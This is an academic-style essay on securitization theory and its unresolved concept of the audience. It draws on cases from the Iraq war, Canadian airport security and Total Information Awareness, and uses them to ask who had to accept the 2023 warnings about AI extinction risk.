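# Who had to be persuaded? Securitization theory's audiences and the AI risk warnings of 2023

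## What is securitization, and what was said about AI in 2023?

Securitization theory is a framework in international relations for studying how governments and publics come to see an issue as a threat to survival, and what they then allow in the name of stopping it. Scholars have applied it to migration, religion, climate change and epidemics, and more recently to artificial intelligence. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Other scholars call these three and their colleagues the Copenhagen School, after the Copenhagen peace research institute where the work began.

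In 2023, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies warned publicly that the technology could cause human extinction. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, treats claims of this kind as attempts at securitization. Under the Copenhagen School's definition, such an attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts it. This raises the historical question of who had to accept the 2023 warnings and whether they did.

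### The Copenhagen School's model

The theory grew out of a dispute at the end of the Cold War over whether security studies should keep to military force or also cover poverty, migration, the environment and many other problems. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, describe how Wæver took neither side. He argued that if every serious problem became a security problem, the label would spread to the whole political agenda. He asked what makes something a security problem, and in 1995 he answered that it becomes one when elites declare it to be one.

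That answer draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of the speech act, an utterance that does something rather than describing something. For example, people marry by saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver thought that an official who invokes security does something similar. The official moves an issue into a category where the state may use any available means, and in doing so makes both a threat and a kind of promise.

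On this view, a danger can be real, but the amount of harm it causes does not by itself determine how a society classifies it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on AI and national security, gives a hypothetical example. Country A builds a coal plant near its border, and the fumes kill ten of country B's citizens a year. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. If A fires a missile that kills five people, B might seriously consider bombing the launch site, although fewer people have died.

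One of the model's five parts is the *securitizing actor*, who declares that something faces an existential threat. The 1998 book lists political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups as likely actors, so people outside the state can take the role, though a speaker with authority has a better chance of succeeding.

The thing in danger is the *referent object*, and people must regard its claim to survival as legitimate. It is often the state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, gives other examples: a ruling ideology, a religious community, a national industry, a single species, and the planet's climate.

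The *existential threat* is a danger to the referent object's survival, not just to its well-being. The actor uses that threat to justify *exceptional measures* that ordinary rules would forbid or slow down, such as the use of force, special powers or the suspension of civil rights. The *audience* is the people the actor tries to convince that such measures are warranted. An actor who has named the threat and called for the measures has made a *securitizing move*.

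Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a scale with three stages. When an issue is non-politicized, the state does not deal with it and hardly anyone debates it. When it is politicized, it is part of public policy. Governments make decisions and spend money on it under the usual procedures, and opponents can argue about it. When it is securitized, those in charge present it as too urgent for ordinary bargaining and claim freedom from rules that would otherwise bind them.

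Issues can move along this scale in both directions. The return from emergency to ordinary politics is called desecuritization, and the Copenhagen School generally preferred it because emergency treatment narrows debate and strengthens people who already hold power. "Success" is therefore a neutral or even slightly ominous word here. It means that people accepted the securitization, regardless of whether the danger was real or the measures were wise.

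A securitizing move on its own is only an attempt. According to the 1998 book, an issue is "securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The book holds that any political order rests on coercion as well as consent, so this acceptance need not come from free and equal discussion. But it also holds that nobody can securitize an issue by pure imposition, so the actor always has to argue the case to some extent. It names conditions that help: a claim that follows the familiar form of security talk, a speaker in a position of authority, and a danger with features that people already find alarming.

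The book is less clear about how much has to follow from acceptance, because it contains two standards. In one passage, which *‘Securitization’ revisited* quotes in its literature review, the claim only has to resonate enough that emergency measures could be justified. In another, which *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* quotes, a successful securitization has three components: an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between states or other units that come from breaking free of rules. A warning that everybody repeats but nobody acts on would meet only the first standard. The difference hardly matters in wartime, when the talk and the action arrive together, but it matters a good deal for AI. Political leaders took up the language of existential risk within months of the first warnings, but very little of what they then did resembled emergency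 rule.

Baele and Thomson describe the Covid-19 pandemic as an apparent textbook case of securitization. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told the French that their country was at war, and in the same week Boris Johnson promised the British "drastic action". In the theory's terms, these leaders were the securitizing actors and the virus was the threat. The referent objects were the nation, the welfare state and individual people. The audience was the citizens, and the exceptional measures included curfews, lockdowns and government direction of industry.

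Acceptance was wide but incomplete. Critics asked for more parliamentary scrutiny and less infringement on personal freedom, and Sweden's leaders largely avoided security language and appealed to individual responsibility. Even in this plain case, the audience was not quite a single group. Macron spoke on television to citizens, who had to comply with the lockdown, but France's state of health emergency also needed the votes of parliament, which passed the law behind it within a week of the speech.

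### Humanity as the referent object

The Covid speeches were mostly about nations, but the AI warnings were about everyone. The Copenhagen School calls securitization on a scale above the state *macrosecuritization*. Its referent object may be a civilization, a universal creed or humanity itself. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a macrosecuritization also organizes smaller ones beneath it, because a single overarching danger gives many national or local fears a common frame. During the Cold War, for example, governments on both sides could present a local conflict as one front in a struggle between two ways of life.

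The Copenhagen School originally expected little securitization at the scale of all humanity. States and nations can easily cast each other as threats, but a danger to the whole species has no obvious enemy. The other difficulty was the audience, since a president can address a nation and a minister a parliament, but humanity has no electorate or legislature that could approve.

In practice, the most powerful states are the nearest substitute. Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, studied ten cases, from the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s to climate change and AI. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which summarizes his results, describes the great powers as both the chief securitizing actors and the chief audiences. Attempts failed when those powers came to believe that national survival, not humanity's, was at stake. The essay counts the ozone hole,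 biological weapons, nuclear winter and nuclear non-proliferation as at least partial successes.

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) is more negative about part of the same record, concluding that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. The disagreement over nuclear weapons probably has more to do with standards than with facts. Limits on who may have the bomb count as success if the goal is restraint, but as failure if the goal is to eliminate the danger. Sears counts a case as a failure if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger, so a macrosecuritization could fail even if its audience fully accepted the warning.

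The model also may not scale up from states to humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, point out that its logic comes from the practice of national security, and that somebody has to decide who speaks for humanity and what protecting it requires. They worry that a powerful group could pass off its own interests as everyone's. This is a practical concern for the warnings of 2023, because a handful of organizations issued them on behalf of eight billion people.

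### The events of 2023

The main warnings and official responses came within eight months.

- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.
- 24 May: Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hobson and Corry cite a *Guardian* report from the following day, according to which Downing Street had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time.
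- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- 21 July: The White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies.
- 13 September: Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and Ackerl cite her in arguing that the narrative of catastrophic AI was already influencing policy.
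- 30 October: President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, among them the United States and China, signed a declaration together with the European Union.

Expert warnings and government responses overlapped. Sunak met three company heads six days before the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and all three later signed it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had addressed its letter to laboratories like theirs. In the theory's terms, the same people were part of the audience in March and securitizing actors by the end of May.

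The reactions differed as well. The leading laboratories did not pause. Sunak's government adopted the word "existential", and von der Leyen repeated a whole sentence from the warnings. The White House obtained promises from companies, which is normal for a government. Biden's order is harder to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who analysed 25 American texts on AI and security, classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as macrosecuritization in the language of threat, which calls for exceptional action. They found that the order relied mainly on the language of risk, which supports precaution and regulation. One could read the order as acceptance of the warning in a milder form or, equally, as a decision to keep AI within ordinary politics, in which case the warning had at most moved the issue up the agenda.

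To choose between these readings, we need to know whose reaction decides the matter, and the original theory gives little help. Wæver wrote in 2003 that the audience is whoever must be convinced for the move to succeed. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* records his further comment that people tend to think of the citizenry, although the answer varies with the political system and the issue. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* still ranks the audience first among the parts of the theory that need more work. In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote of "the audience", in the singular. The 2023 warnings reached engineers, voters, heads of government, legislators and civil servants at more or less the same time, and the book has no rule for deciding which of them had to be convinced.

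## Why is the audience a weak point in the theory?

The 1998 book does not specify who must be convinced. Thierry Balzacq, a Belgian scholar of international relations, argued in 2005 that a sharper definition would not fix this, because the problem came from the theory of language from which Wæver had started. In *The Three Faces of Securitization*, the article behind much of the later debate on audiences, he argued that the Copenhagen School had combined two incompatible ideas of what securitization is, only one of which allows for an audience.

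### Three acts in one utterance

Balzacq's argument rests on Austin's distinction between three things a speaker does in a single utterance. Suppose a passenger says to a driver, "There's ice on the bridge." The *locutionary act* is saying those words with their ordinary meaning. The *illocutionary act* is what the passenger does in saying them, here warning the driver. The *perlocutionary act* is what the passenger brings about by saying them, perhaps scaring the driver into slowing down.

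A speaker can easily warn someone without frightening them. A driver who understands a passenger's warning but keeps the same speed has still been warned. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, explains the difference as one between convention and natural effect. Speakers of a language share rules about what counts as a warning or a promise, and those rules commit whoever makes one. Whether the driver brakes depends not on a rule but on the driver's nerves and trust in the passenger, so the passenger can try to produce that effect but cannot guarantee it.

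Austin also set out conditions for an illocutionary act to succeed. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, and the right people must carry it out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. For example, a guest who says "I do" at someone else's wedding does not become married. None of these conditions requires the speaker to change anyone's mind.

### Balzacq's dilemma

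Wæver's early view, in a 1989 paper, was that Austin's illocutionary act does the securitizing. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, a 2014 article on official claims about Iraqi weapons, identifies instantaneity as the most striking feature of his 1995 formulation. In that formulation, saying "security" completes the securitization rather than starting a longer social process. The 1998 book, however, added the audience's acceptance as a condition.

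Balzacq replied that the school could not claim both that saying "security" is itself the act and that an audience has to agree. If saying it is the act, then a minister with the right standing who uses the right words has securitized the issue, whatever the listeners think, and the theory needs no audience. If an audience has to agree, then success depends on persuasion, which is a perlocutionary effect. In that case the utterance alone does not securitize anything, and the theory needs an account of how speakers persuade.

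He found the same uncertainty in the school's working method. The 1998 book lists three types of unit for researchers to look for: referent objects, securitizing actors and functional actors. Functional actors are people or organizations that affect events in a field without making the security claim or being the thing under threat, such as a polluting company in an environmental dispute. The audience is not on the list, so a researcher could follow the method and finish a study without asking whether anybody agreed with the security claim.

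Balzacq (2018), in *Théories de la sécuritisation, 1989-2018*, blamed the problem on an unfinished theoretical adjustment. Wæver's first papers centred on the speaker. He then wanted to bring securitization back into politics, where people argue and decide together, and to avoid the idea that a lone sovereign declares the emergency. So he gave the audience a prominent part but neither theorized it nor changed the original model to fit. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, thought the focus on the speaker and the role of the audience were so different that they formed separate centres of gravity. Matt McDonald expected the school would eventually have to choose between them.

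### Persuasion, context and power

Balzacq chose persuasion and proposed to treat securitization as a strategic practice, in which a speaker tries to convince a particular audience that some development is a threat that calls for an immediate policy. Whether this works depends on the audience's existing feelings, needs and interests, which the speaker has to understand and address. It also depends on context, since talk of invasion is more convincing when there are troops at the border, and on power, meaning both the speaker's authority and the listener's ability to grant or refuse what the speaker wants.

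This picture allows for methods that fit poorly with Austin's conditions. Austin expected people who perform certain acts to have the thoughts and intentions that go with them. Balzacq observed that many security claims work even though they break this sincerity rule. Politicians use metaphors, stereotypes, silence and sometimes lies to persuade.

He then distinguished two kinds of support that a persuaded audience can give the speaker. *Formal support* is a binding decision by an institution, such as a parliamentary vote that mandates the government to act. *Moral support* is wider approval, usually the public's, which makes that decision easier to obtain. Governments look for both. A leader who wins the vote without the voters' support loses credibility, and a public issue is more likely to become a security matter when formal and moral support coincide.

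Balzacq held that moral support is generally necessary but insufficient. A government with public support for a war may still need the legislature's approval. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* quotes his remark that states can do without the UN Security Council but need their own legislature to launch military action. By his criterion, an audience is decisive if it has a direct causal connection with the desired goal, meaning that it can supply or withhold what the speaker is trying to obtain. That audience may be a parliament in the case of a war, but it would be shoppers in the case of a consumer boycott.

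### Britain's decision to invade Iraq

Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, applied these ideas to Britain's decision to join the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The prime minister, Tony Blair, was the securitizing actor, and the threat was Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Roe divided the process into a *stage of identification*, which concerns whether the issue is a security matter at all, and a *stage of mobilization*, which concerns whether extraordinary means are justified. The general public can give valuable moral support in the first stage, but Roe found Parliament's formal support more crucial in the second.

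The two audiences, the public and Parliament, could disagree sharply. In February 2003 hundreds of thousands of people marched through London against the Iraq war. On 18 March the House of Commons voted 412 to 149 to back the government, and the invasion began two days later. *‘Securitization’ revisited* summarizes Roe's case as one in which Blair lacked the moral support of public opinion but still secured Parliament's formal agreement.

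That summary needs some care, because people can agree about a danger without agreeing about the remedy. Polls before the invasion found that most Britons would support a war with United Nations backing and that far fewer would support one without it. Many people evidently thought Saddam Hussein was dangerous but did not want British troops sent without that backing. Roe's two stages account for this position, which would look confused under a single yes-or-no test of acceptance.

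The case also fits poorly with Balzacq's view that moral support is generally necessary. Blair's immediate policy went ahead without majority enthusiasm, and with less difficulty than that view would suggest. The word "generally" does allow for exceptions, and the distrust that followed Blair for years afterwards is consistent with the warning about lost credibility.

The formal side is also complicated, because British law did not require the vote. A prime minister could commit forces under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name. Blair went to the Commons largely because his own party pressed for it, but once he had, a defeat would have made it very hard to go on. Parliament's consent was therefore politically necessary though not legally required, and later writers built this distinction into their classifications of audiences.

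*To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024) compares Britain with Germany, which stayed out of the war, and attributes the difference to the individual choices of Blair and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder. This is partly compatible with an explanation based on the audience, since Blair's choice explains why there was a securitizing move in Britain and the Commons vote explains why it succeeded. The comparison also shows that an audience cannot explain the whole outcome, because it cannot accept a claim that nobody makes. Yet Schröder was campaigning for re-election when he came out against the war in 2002 and may have had voters in mind, so an audience may have an influence before anyone formally addresses it.

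### Is the dilemma real?

Defenders of the Copenhagen School deny that it ever faced Balzacq's choice. In *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, Gad and Petersen (2011) call the position he attacked, in which a speaker imposes their will on passive listeners, a straw man. They write that Wæver never thought the speaker completes the illocutionary act alone, because its force depends on a context that speaker and listeners share.

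Vuori develops this defence most fully. He argues that Balzacq misunderstood what a focus on the speech act involves. An illocutionary act changes people's rights and duties, which exist only because the relevant people recognize them. Vuori borrows a formula from the philosopher John Searle, "X counts as Y in context C". Printed paper counts as money in a country because people there treat it as money. Similarly, an issue can come to count as a security matter, which gives officials powers over it that they would otherwise lack.

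Betting, one of Austin's own examples, supports Vuori's point. "I bet you ten pounds it rains tomorrow" creates no bet until somebody says "Done". The other person has to accept the offer, but the speaker has not persuaded them that it will rain. They take the bet because they disagree. An illocutionary act can therefore depend on the audience's acceptance. Balzacq was wrong to infer that the audience doesn't matter whenever the utterance is itself the act, and the theory does not contradict itself in the way he supposed.

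The word "acceptance" is still ambiguous. Vuori distinguishes audiences that provide moral support from audiences that can alter rights and duties. The first kind responds to a speech with belief or alarm, which are perlocutionary effects. The second kind can do something that has force by convention. In the Iraq vote, a Labour MP who doubted the intelligence but followed the party line gave Blair as much authority as an MP who believed it. A marcher's conviction had no effect on anyone's legal powers. Acceptance can therefore mean believing a claim or authorizing a measure, and people may do either without the other.

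Vuori wants scholars to study the two effects separately because they call for different methods. A researcher can work out the illocutionary force of a speech from the speech itself, but has to look elsewhere to learn what listeners felt or did. He also distinguishes the *satisfaction* of a securitizing act, which means performing it according to its conventions, from its *success*, which means achieving the speaker's purpose. Even a failed attempt can matter, because it becomes part of the background to later speakers' claims.

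Vuori objects that if context explains securitization, as in Balzacq's approach, scholars will end up describing each situation in full detail, with little left to compare. Worse, in his view, treating the speaker's act as the product of a chain of causes removes the speaker's responsibility. This is a reasonable worry about theory, but it does not help with a historical question about influence. On Vuori's own terms, the texts of the 2023 AI warnings can show what their signatories were doing in issuing them, but not whether anyone was convinced.

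His defence also works best where a procedure already exists. Vuori contrasts securitization with deterrence, which nobody can achieve by convention because it happens only if the enemy actually holds back. A government can bring about some kinds of securitization by convention, as when it declares war, but Vuori grants that such cases are unusual and need strict codification. Most security claims have no counterpart to "Done", no recognized reply from a recognized person that settles the matter. So the Copenhagen School can answer the charge of contradiction but still cannot say who must reply, or how.

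### Can the theory do without an audience?

Rita Floyd, a British-based scholar of security ethics, went further, suggesting that if no one can say what the audience is for, perhaps the theory should drop it. In a 2011 article quoted in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, she called it "a normative concept in analytical disguise", meaning that it came from Wæver's view of how politics ought to work rather than from observing how it does. Most scholars in the field share his preference for ordinary politics. Floyd suspected that by insisting on an audience's consent, they reduce the number of cases they have to recognize as securitization.

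Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, replaces the audience with three requirements. First, someone must identify a threat that justifies a response. Second, that person, or someone acting on their instructions, must then change their behaviour. Third, the actor must justify the change by citing the same threat. The measures need not be exceptional, and nobody else has to approve.

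Floyd argues for dropping the audience, starting from the term's ordinary meaning in the philosophy of language: whoever the speaker addresses. She defines a securitizing move as a warning to an aggressor, a promise to protect a referent object, or both. She then works through six scenarios to see whether the addressee's answer decides the outcome. If an aggressor accepts the warning and backs down, there is no need to act, so securitization in Floyd's sense fails even though the speaker got what they wanted. If the aggressor refuses, action becomes more likely. If the people under protection reject the promise, the speaker may drop the matter or go ahead anyway. Her example of going ahead is again Iraq, where, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan observed, there was no evidence that ordinary people wanted the United States to free them. The remaining scenarios cover warnings that come with action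 already attached, promises that people accept, and referent objects that cannot answer at all.

The six scenarios establish that an addressee's agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for action. They provide much less evidence about the kind of audience Roe studied. The House of Commons mattered because it could have stopped Blair, not because it was the aggressor he was warning or among those he promised to protect. None of the scenarios includes such a body. Floyd's definition assumes an actor who is already free to act or give orders. Many presidents and prime ministers are not, and in those cases an analyst has to find out who could have refused them.

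Floyd's charge about Wæver's motives does not settle the issue either. He may well have had moral reasons for wanting securitizing actors to face an audience, but audiences could still have the influence he hoped for. Floyd concedes that they sometimes matter and that scholars can investigate whether one did in a given case. This points to the part of her criticism that holds up best, which is that historians should look for acceptance in the evidence rather than use a definition that guarantees it.

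Floyd's scheme would also change how one describes the 2023 warnings. She uses the term "securitizing actor" only for people who can act on a threat themselves or instruct others to. Pressure groups can only make what she calls securitizing requests, and a government that takes up a request becomes the actor, not the audience. On that view, the Center for AI Safety was asking somebody else to securitize AI. But this makes the step from request to government action a separate subject, and the question of persuasion is about that step.

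Floyd's third requirement, a stated link between the measure and the threat, is more useful. She objects to treating any new policy as proof of securitization, because officials might have adopted it regardless. Such a link is evidence, but hardly conclusive, because Floyd accepts that securitizing actors can be insincere, and an insincere leader can cite a fashionable danger to justify a policy they already wanted.

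The opposite response to Balzacq was to give the audience a larger role. *Agents without agency* (Côté 2016) combined the findings of 32 empirical studies to examine who the audience was and how it took part. Côté found active audiences that had a real effect on how a group came to understand its security, whereas the theory treated them as people who merely say yes or no, hence the title. *Social Securitization Theory*, his earlier doctoral thesis, treats the audience as helping both to construct the threat and to choose the policy. In Britain in 2003, for example, unease among Labour MPs was one reason Blair spent weeks seeking a second United Nations resolution, so the MPs affected policy well before they voted on it.

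*The Audience in Securitization Theory* sides with Côté and agrees with him that Floyd read the Copenhagen School selectively. Côté's evidence shows that audiences can bargain over the terms as well as approve or reject them. But it cannot show that an audience is always necessary, because the studies came from researchers whose theory already included one. They had good reason to look for an audience and were less likely to study cases in which officials consulted nobody.

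### Which audience, and when?

An active audience is no easier to identify than a passive one. Stritzel complained that empirical researchers often cannot tell which audience matters, when and why it matters, or when it counts as persuaded. Wæver has acknowledged that the concept needs "a better definition and probably differentiation". According to Balzacq, Wæver and Buzan concluded in 2009 that identifying the relevant audience is difficult and perhaps impossible.

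This objection has held up best, and it applies to Balzacq's own remedy too. His test of a direct causal connection works well when a constitution names the body that must consent. Elsewhere, a researcher has to know what the speaker wanted and what produced the result before the test can identify an audience. The reasoning risks becoming circular, with the audience defined as whoever approved the policy and the policy taken as proof of their approval. Balzacq wrote in 2011 that the relevant audience may be hard to identify because political regimes differ in the audiences they tolerate and value. Later scholars tried to sort audiences by social setting or by the source of their authority, while Balzacq turned part of his attention to policy tools, which researchers can study even when they can't identify a particular audience.

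Deciding when an audience has accepted a securitizing move is no easier. *‘Securitization’ revisited* mentions a study of trafficking in Central Asia that proposed a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but objects that policies can change by very different degrees. Vuori rules out changes in behaviour as a criterion. He adds that no political speech convinces everyone equally, and cites a scale by Karyotis and colleagues that runs from overwhelming failure, through precarious and conflicted success, to overwhelming success.

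Formal support has a set threshold. Parliament's acceptance was complete even though 149 MPs voted against Blair, because the House requires only a majority. No rule fixes what share of the public, or of a scientific field, has to agree before it counts as having accepted a threat. Anyone who claims that such an audience was persuaded has to say what would count as agreement, ideally before looking at the result.

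## How can the audience be divided?

In 2008 Mark Salter, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, proposed that a securitizing move usually goes before several audiences, each with its own rules for accepting a threat. The same claim can therefore succeed with one audience and fail with another. He suggested, for example, that in the 1980s and 1990s scientists or officials might have accepted global warming as a security threat while politicians and the public did not.

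Later writers divided the audience differently, some by the part people play in making policy and others by whether the law requires their consent. The differences are easiest to see when somebody asked for new powers and failed to get them.

### Security as a performance

Salter built his model on the work of Erving Goffman, a sociologist who described everyday life in the language of the theatre. A waiter may be courteous in the dining room, which Goffman called the front, and then mock the same customers in the kitchen, which he called backstage. Performers choose which facts to stress and which to play down, and the audience has to know the conventions too. Salter pointed out that spectators with the cheapest tickets to Shakespeare's plays might throw food at the actors, but people in Stratford today would probably disapprove of this.

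Salter distinguished four social contexts of this kind, which he called *settings*. Each has rules about who may speak, what they may say and what the listeners hear.

In the *popular* setting, the audience is the general public. Politicians, journalists, clergy and campaign groups can speak there, and public trust counts for more than formal qualifications. The stories are simple, often with a single culprit, and they draw on images that everyone remembers, such as the second plane hitting the World Trade Center. Salter used the word "entropy" for the way a threat fades from people's minds unless somebody keeps working to keep it there.

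The audience in the *elite* setting is political decision-makers. Ministers' advisers, agency heads and organizations with a recognized stake can address them, and the argument is mostly about who should hold which powers. Decision-makers consider both the danger and their chances of staying in office.

Government officials and auditors make up the *technocratic* audience. The people who address them have standing to do so because of the post they hold, and they speak in the language of mandates, budgets and performance. A proposal is more likely to persuade this audience if it fits the existing rules and if somebody can measure whether it works.

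The *scientific* audience is academics and technical experts. With this audience, a speaker needs credentials and evidence that specialists respect. Salter's example is the Minutemen, volunteers who patrolled the American border with Mexico. They influenced public opinion but took no part in academic debates about border security.

A claim can change as it moves between settings. Salter illustrated this with the American claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Officials' reports were quite ambiguous. Some of the ambiguity disappeared when officials summarized the reports for political leaders, and more disappeared when the leaders addressed the public. The speeches alone would therefore give a poor idea of what had persuaded the leaders.

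Salter also used the backstage to answer Balzacq, who had argued that securitization sometimes happens through policy tools, without any audience's explicit assent. Salter replied that these cases still have an audience the public does not see, because bureaucrats, consultants or members of parliament have to agree that a measure is appropriate or useful before it goes ahead. Such approval is often needed, but counting everyone who gives it as an audience makes the concept very broad. If every colleague who has to approve a memo is an audience, finding one no longer does much to explain how a policy came about.

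### Four questions about success

Salter replaced the yes-or-no test of acceptance with four questions, each of which can have an answer of degree:

1. How far do people still discuss the issue as part of a wider political debate?
2. Do they accept the description of the threat as existential?
3. Do they accept the proposed solution?
4. Does the securitizing actor receive new or emergency powers?

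The first question runs in the opposite direction to the others, because continuing debate suggests the issue is still part of ordinary politics. The second and third questions separate belief in a danger from support for a remedy, as many Britons did over Iraq in 2003.

Only some audiences can answer the fourth question. A conference of physicists, for example, may believe in a threat and endorse a solution, but it has no emergency powers to grant. Salter also worded the question for an actor that wants powers for itself. Campaigners usually want the government to have them, and in those cases it makes more sense to ask whether anyone received new powers because of the warning.

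### The airport agency that wanted to fight terrorism

Salter developed the model by studying airport security in Canada. Before the September 2001 attacks on the United States, airlines and airports there screened passengers to standards set by Transport Canada, the federal transport department. Afterwards, the government created the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA), a state-owned corporation that took over all passenger screening on 31 December 2002. Salter considered this a successful and even easy securitization, because the attackers had got through airport security and television had shown the result live.

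McGuire (2013), in *‘Securing’ the Homeland?*, reaches a different verdict about Canada as a whole. She compares it with the United States and concludes that only the Americans securitized domestic security after the attacks. Canadian leaders preferred a more restrained approach based on legislation and intelligence, partly because they remembered 1970. That year the government imposed martial law in Quebec over two kidnappings and arrested about five hundred people, most of whom had no part in the violence. Both verdicts could be right, because a government can treat airport screening as an emergency and terrorism in general as a matter for ordinary law. The answer depends on how broadly the researcher defines the issue.

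On the original model, the Canadian story would end with the creation of the agency. Salter was more interested in 2004 to 2007, when CATSA's executives tried to expand its role. The law allowed its staff to look for prohibited items and check the identity of some airport workers, under a detailed order from Transport Canada. The executives wanted CATSA to become a counter-terrorism agency, with access to intelligence, more control over staffing and equipment, and permission to use methods such as behavioural profiling (picking out passengers by how they act).

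They made their main attempt in the elite setting. In November 2005 the transport minister appointed a panel of three experts to conduct the five-year review that CATSA's founding law required. The panel received submissions from more than forty organizations and individuals. In its own papers, CATSA stressed the terrorist threat and the need for a consistent national approach. The airports argued that their own private guards could handle screening efficiently, and Montreal's airport authority strongly opposed expanding CATSA's mandate. In terms of Salter's questions, the elite audience accepted the threat but rejected the solution. The panel and the minister, by then Lawrence Cannon, agreed that terrorism was a serious threat to aviation but refused to give CATSA more powers. In September 2007 Cannon announced that CATSA would concentrate on its core job of screening.

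The public seemed to want more from CATSA. In 2006 a reporter from the *Journal de Montréal* got into restricted areas of the city's airport several times, once through a disused hangar and sometimes by walking in as if he belonged there. CATSA staffed none of the checkpoints he passed and had no responsibility for the perimeter, but the press blamed it, and Cannon summoned its chairman and chief executive to Ottawa. On an earlier television programme, a whistle-blower had said CATSA put customer service ahead of security. Salter concluded that the public held the agency responsible for the whole airport, and that an audience may therefore demand more securitization than the government has proposed.

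This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Salter inferred public opinion mainly from media coverage, including one newspaper's editorial, and a reader angry about an open gate does not necessarily want behavioural profiling. But the episode shows how much a public story can simplify a complicated system. CATSA's staff knew the limits of their legal duties better than any journalist, yet could not convince people that the breach was someone else's responsibility.

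CATSA had also asked academics for help. Government policy required it to practise risk management, which involves estimating how likely and harmful various events are, then deciding which to prevent, reduce or tolerate. In 2005 the International Centre for Comparative Criminology held two seminars, in Paris and Montreal. Many of the scholars there doubted that the method would work for terrorism, because nobody could calculate the risk of an attack with any confidence. The criminologist Richard Ericson warned that risk-management systems could invade privacy and discriminate against people. The scholars argued that if screening could not guarantee safety, decisions about it should remain open to political debate. Salter interpreted this as an attempt at desecuritization. It failed because no other audience adopted the argument.

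The technocratic audience was the Auditor-General, who checks the management of state bodies on Parliament's behalf. Auditors examined CATSA between November 2005 and June 2006, and CATSA's executives used the audit to press for a wider mandate. The auditors noted that CATSA did not want its limited mandate to constrain it, but they assessed its performance within that mandate and declined to consider whether the mandate should change.

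Salter counted this neutrality as a rejection because the auditors did not accept security as a reason to reopen the question. That seems too strong. The Auditor-General had no power to change the mandate, so declining to discuss it was hardly a judgment on the threat or the remedy. It is more accurate to say that the executives had gone to the wrong audience. Salter had inside knowledge as one of the outside experts whom the auditors consulted, but readers can check his account only against a redacted version of the report.

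CATSA failed because Cannon, who could assign the agency new duties, chose not to. Public anger did not win it the powers, and the academics' doubts do not appear to have caused the refusal. Salter's model describes all four audiences well but does not explain why one mattered so much more than the rest. *‘Securitization’ revisited* similarly criticizes him for leaving the settings unconnected, which makes it difficult to follow a policy as it develops. It advises researchers to look for the "enabling audience" (in CATSA's case, the minister), which ultimately gives the actor, or some other authority, the power to act.

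### Total Information Awareness

Salter returned to failure in a 2011 chapter on American counter-terrorism programmes, complaining that securitization theory had no coherent model of it. Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, lists the chapter among the few exceptions to a general neglect of failure. He traces that neglect to the 1998 book, in which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde said that security analysis was mainly interested in successful cases. He objects that studying only successes is a poor way to find causes. Even if every success had a respected speaker, researchers could not tell whether respect made the difference, because the failures may have had respected speakers too.

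Salter studied Total Information Awareness, a programme launched in 2002 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It aimed to find out whether computers could detect preparations for a terrorist attack by searching government and commercial databases. As *The Audience in Securitization Theory* summarizes his account, three audiences supported the programme: the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld (elite), DARPA itself (technocratic) and a review committee (scientific). The Senate, which Salter classed as the popular audience, rejected it, so the securitizing move failed.

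The opposition grew over several months. In January 2003 the Senate adopted an amendment on the programme from Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon. In *Congress Should not Prematurely Short-Circuit the Total Information Awareness Program*, Rosenzweig (2003) notes that the House of Representatives had passed nothing comparable, so negotiators from both chambers had to settle the matter. In May the Defense Department published a report required by Congress. According to Brookings (2016), the department used the report to promise that privacy and civil liberties would be central to the programme, and to rename the programme Terrorism Information Awareness.

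Critics were still unhappy. Many distrusted the programme's head, John Poindexter, because of his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, and he resigned that summer after a separate row over a planned futures market in terrorism. In September Congress cut off the programme's funding and closed his office.

American librarians had an unexpected influence on this debate. They had little political power, but Salter thought the public saw them as disinterested defenders of privacy and free speech. He used them to argue that a speaker's power doesn't reliably predict whether they will persuade the public. The example supports his claim that each setting has its own rules about authority, although it doesn't show that the librarians changed any senator's vote.

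The final vote is weaker evidence of opposition to the programme than it looks. National Review (2003), in a piece defending the programme, reported that the Senate approved the bill ending its funding by 95 votes to none. But this was a $368 billion defence bill that also paid for the rebuilding of Iraq and a new fighter aircraft, and few senators would have voted against all of that to save one research programme.

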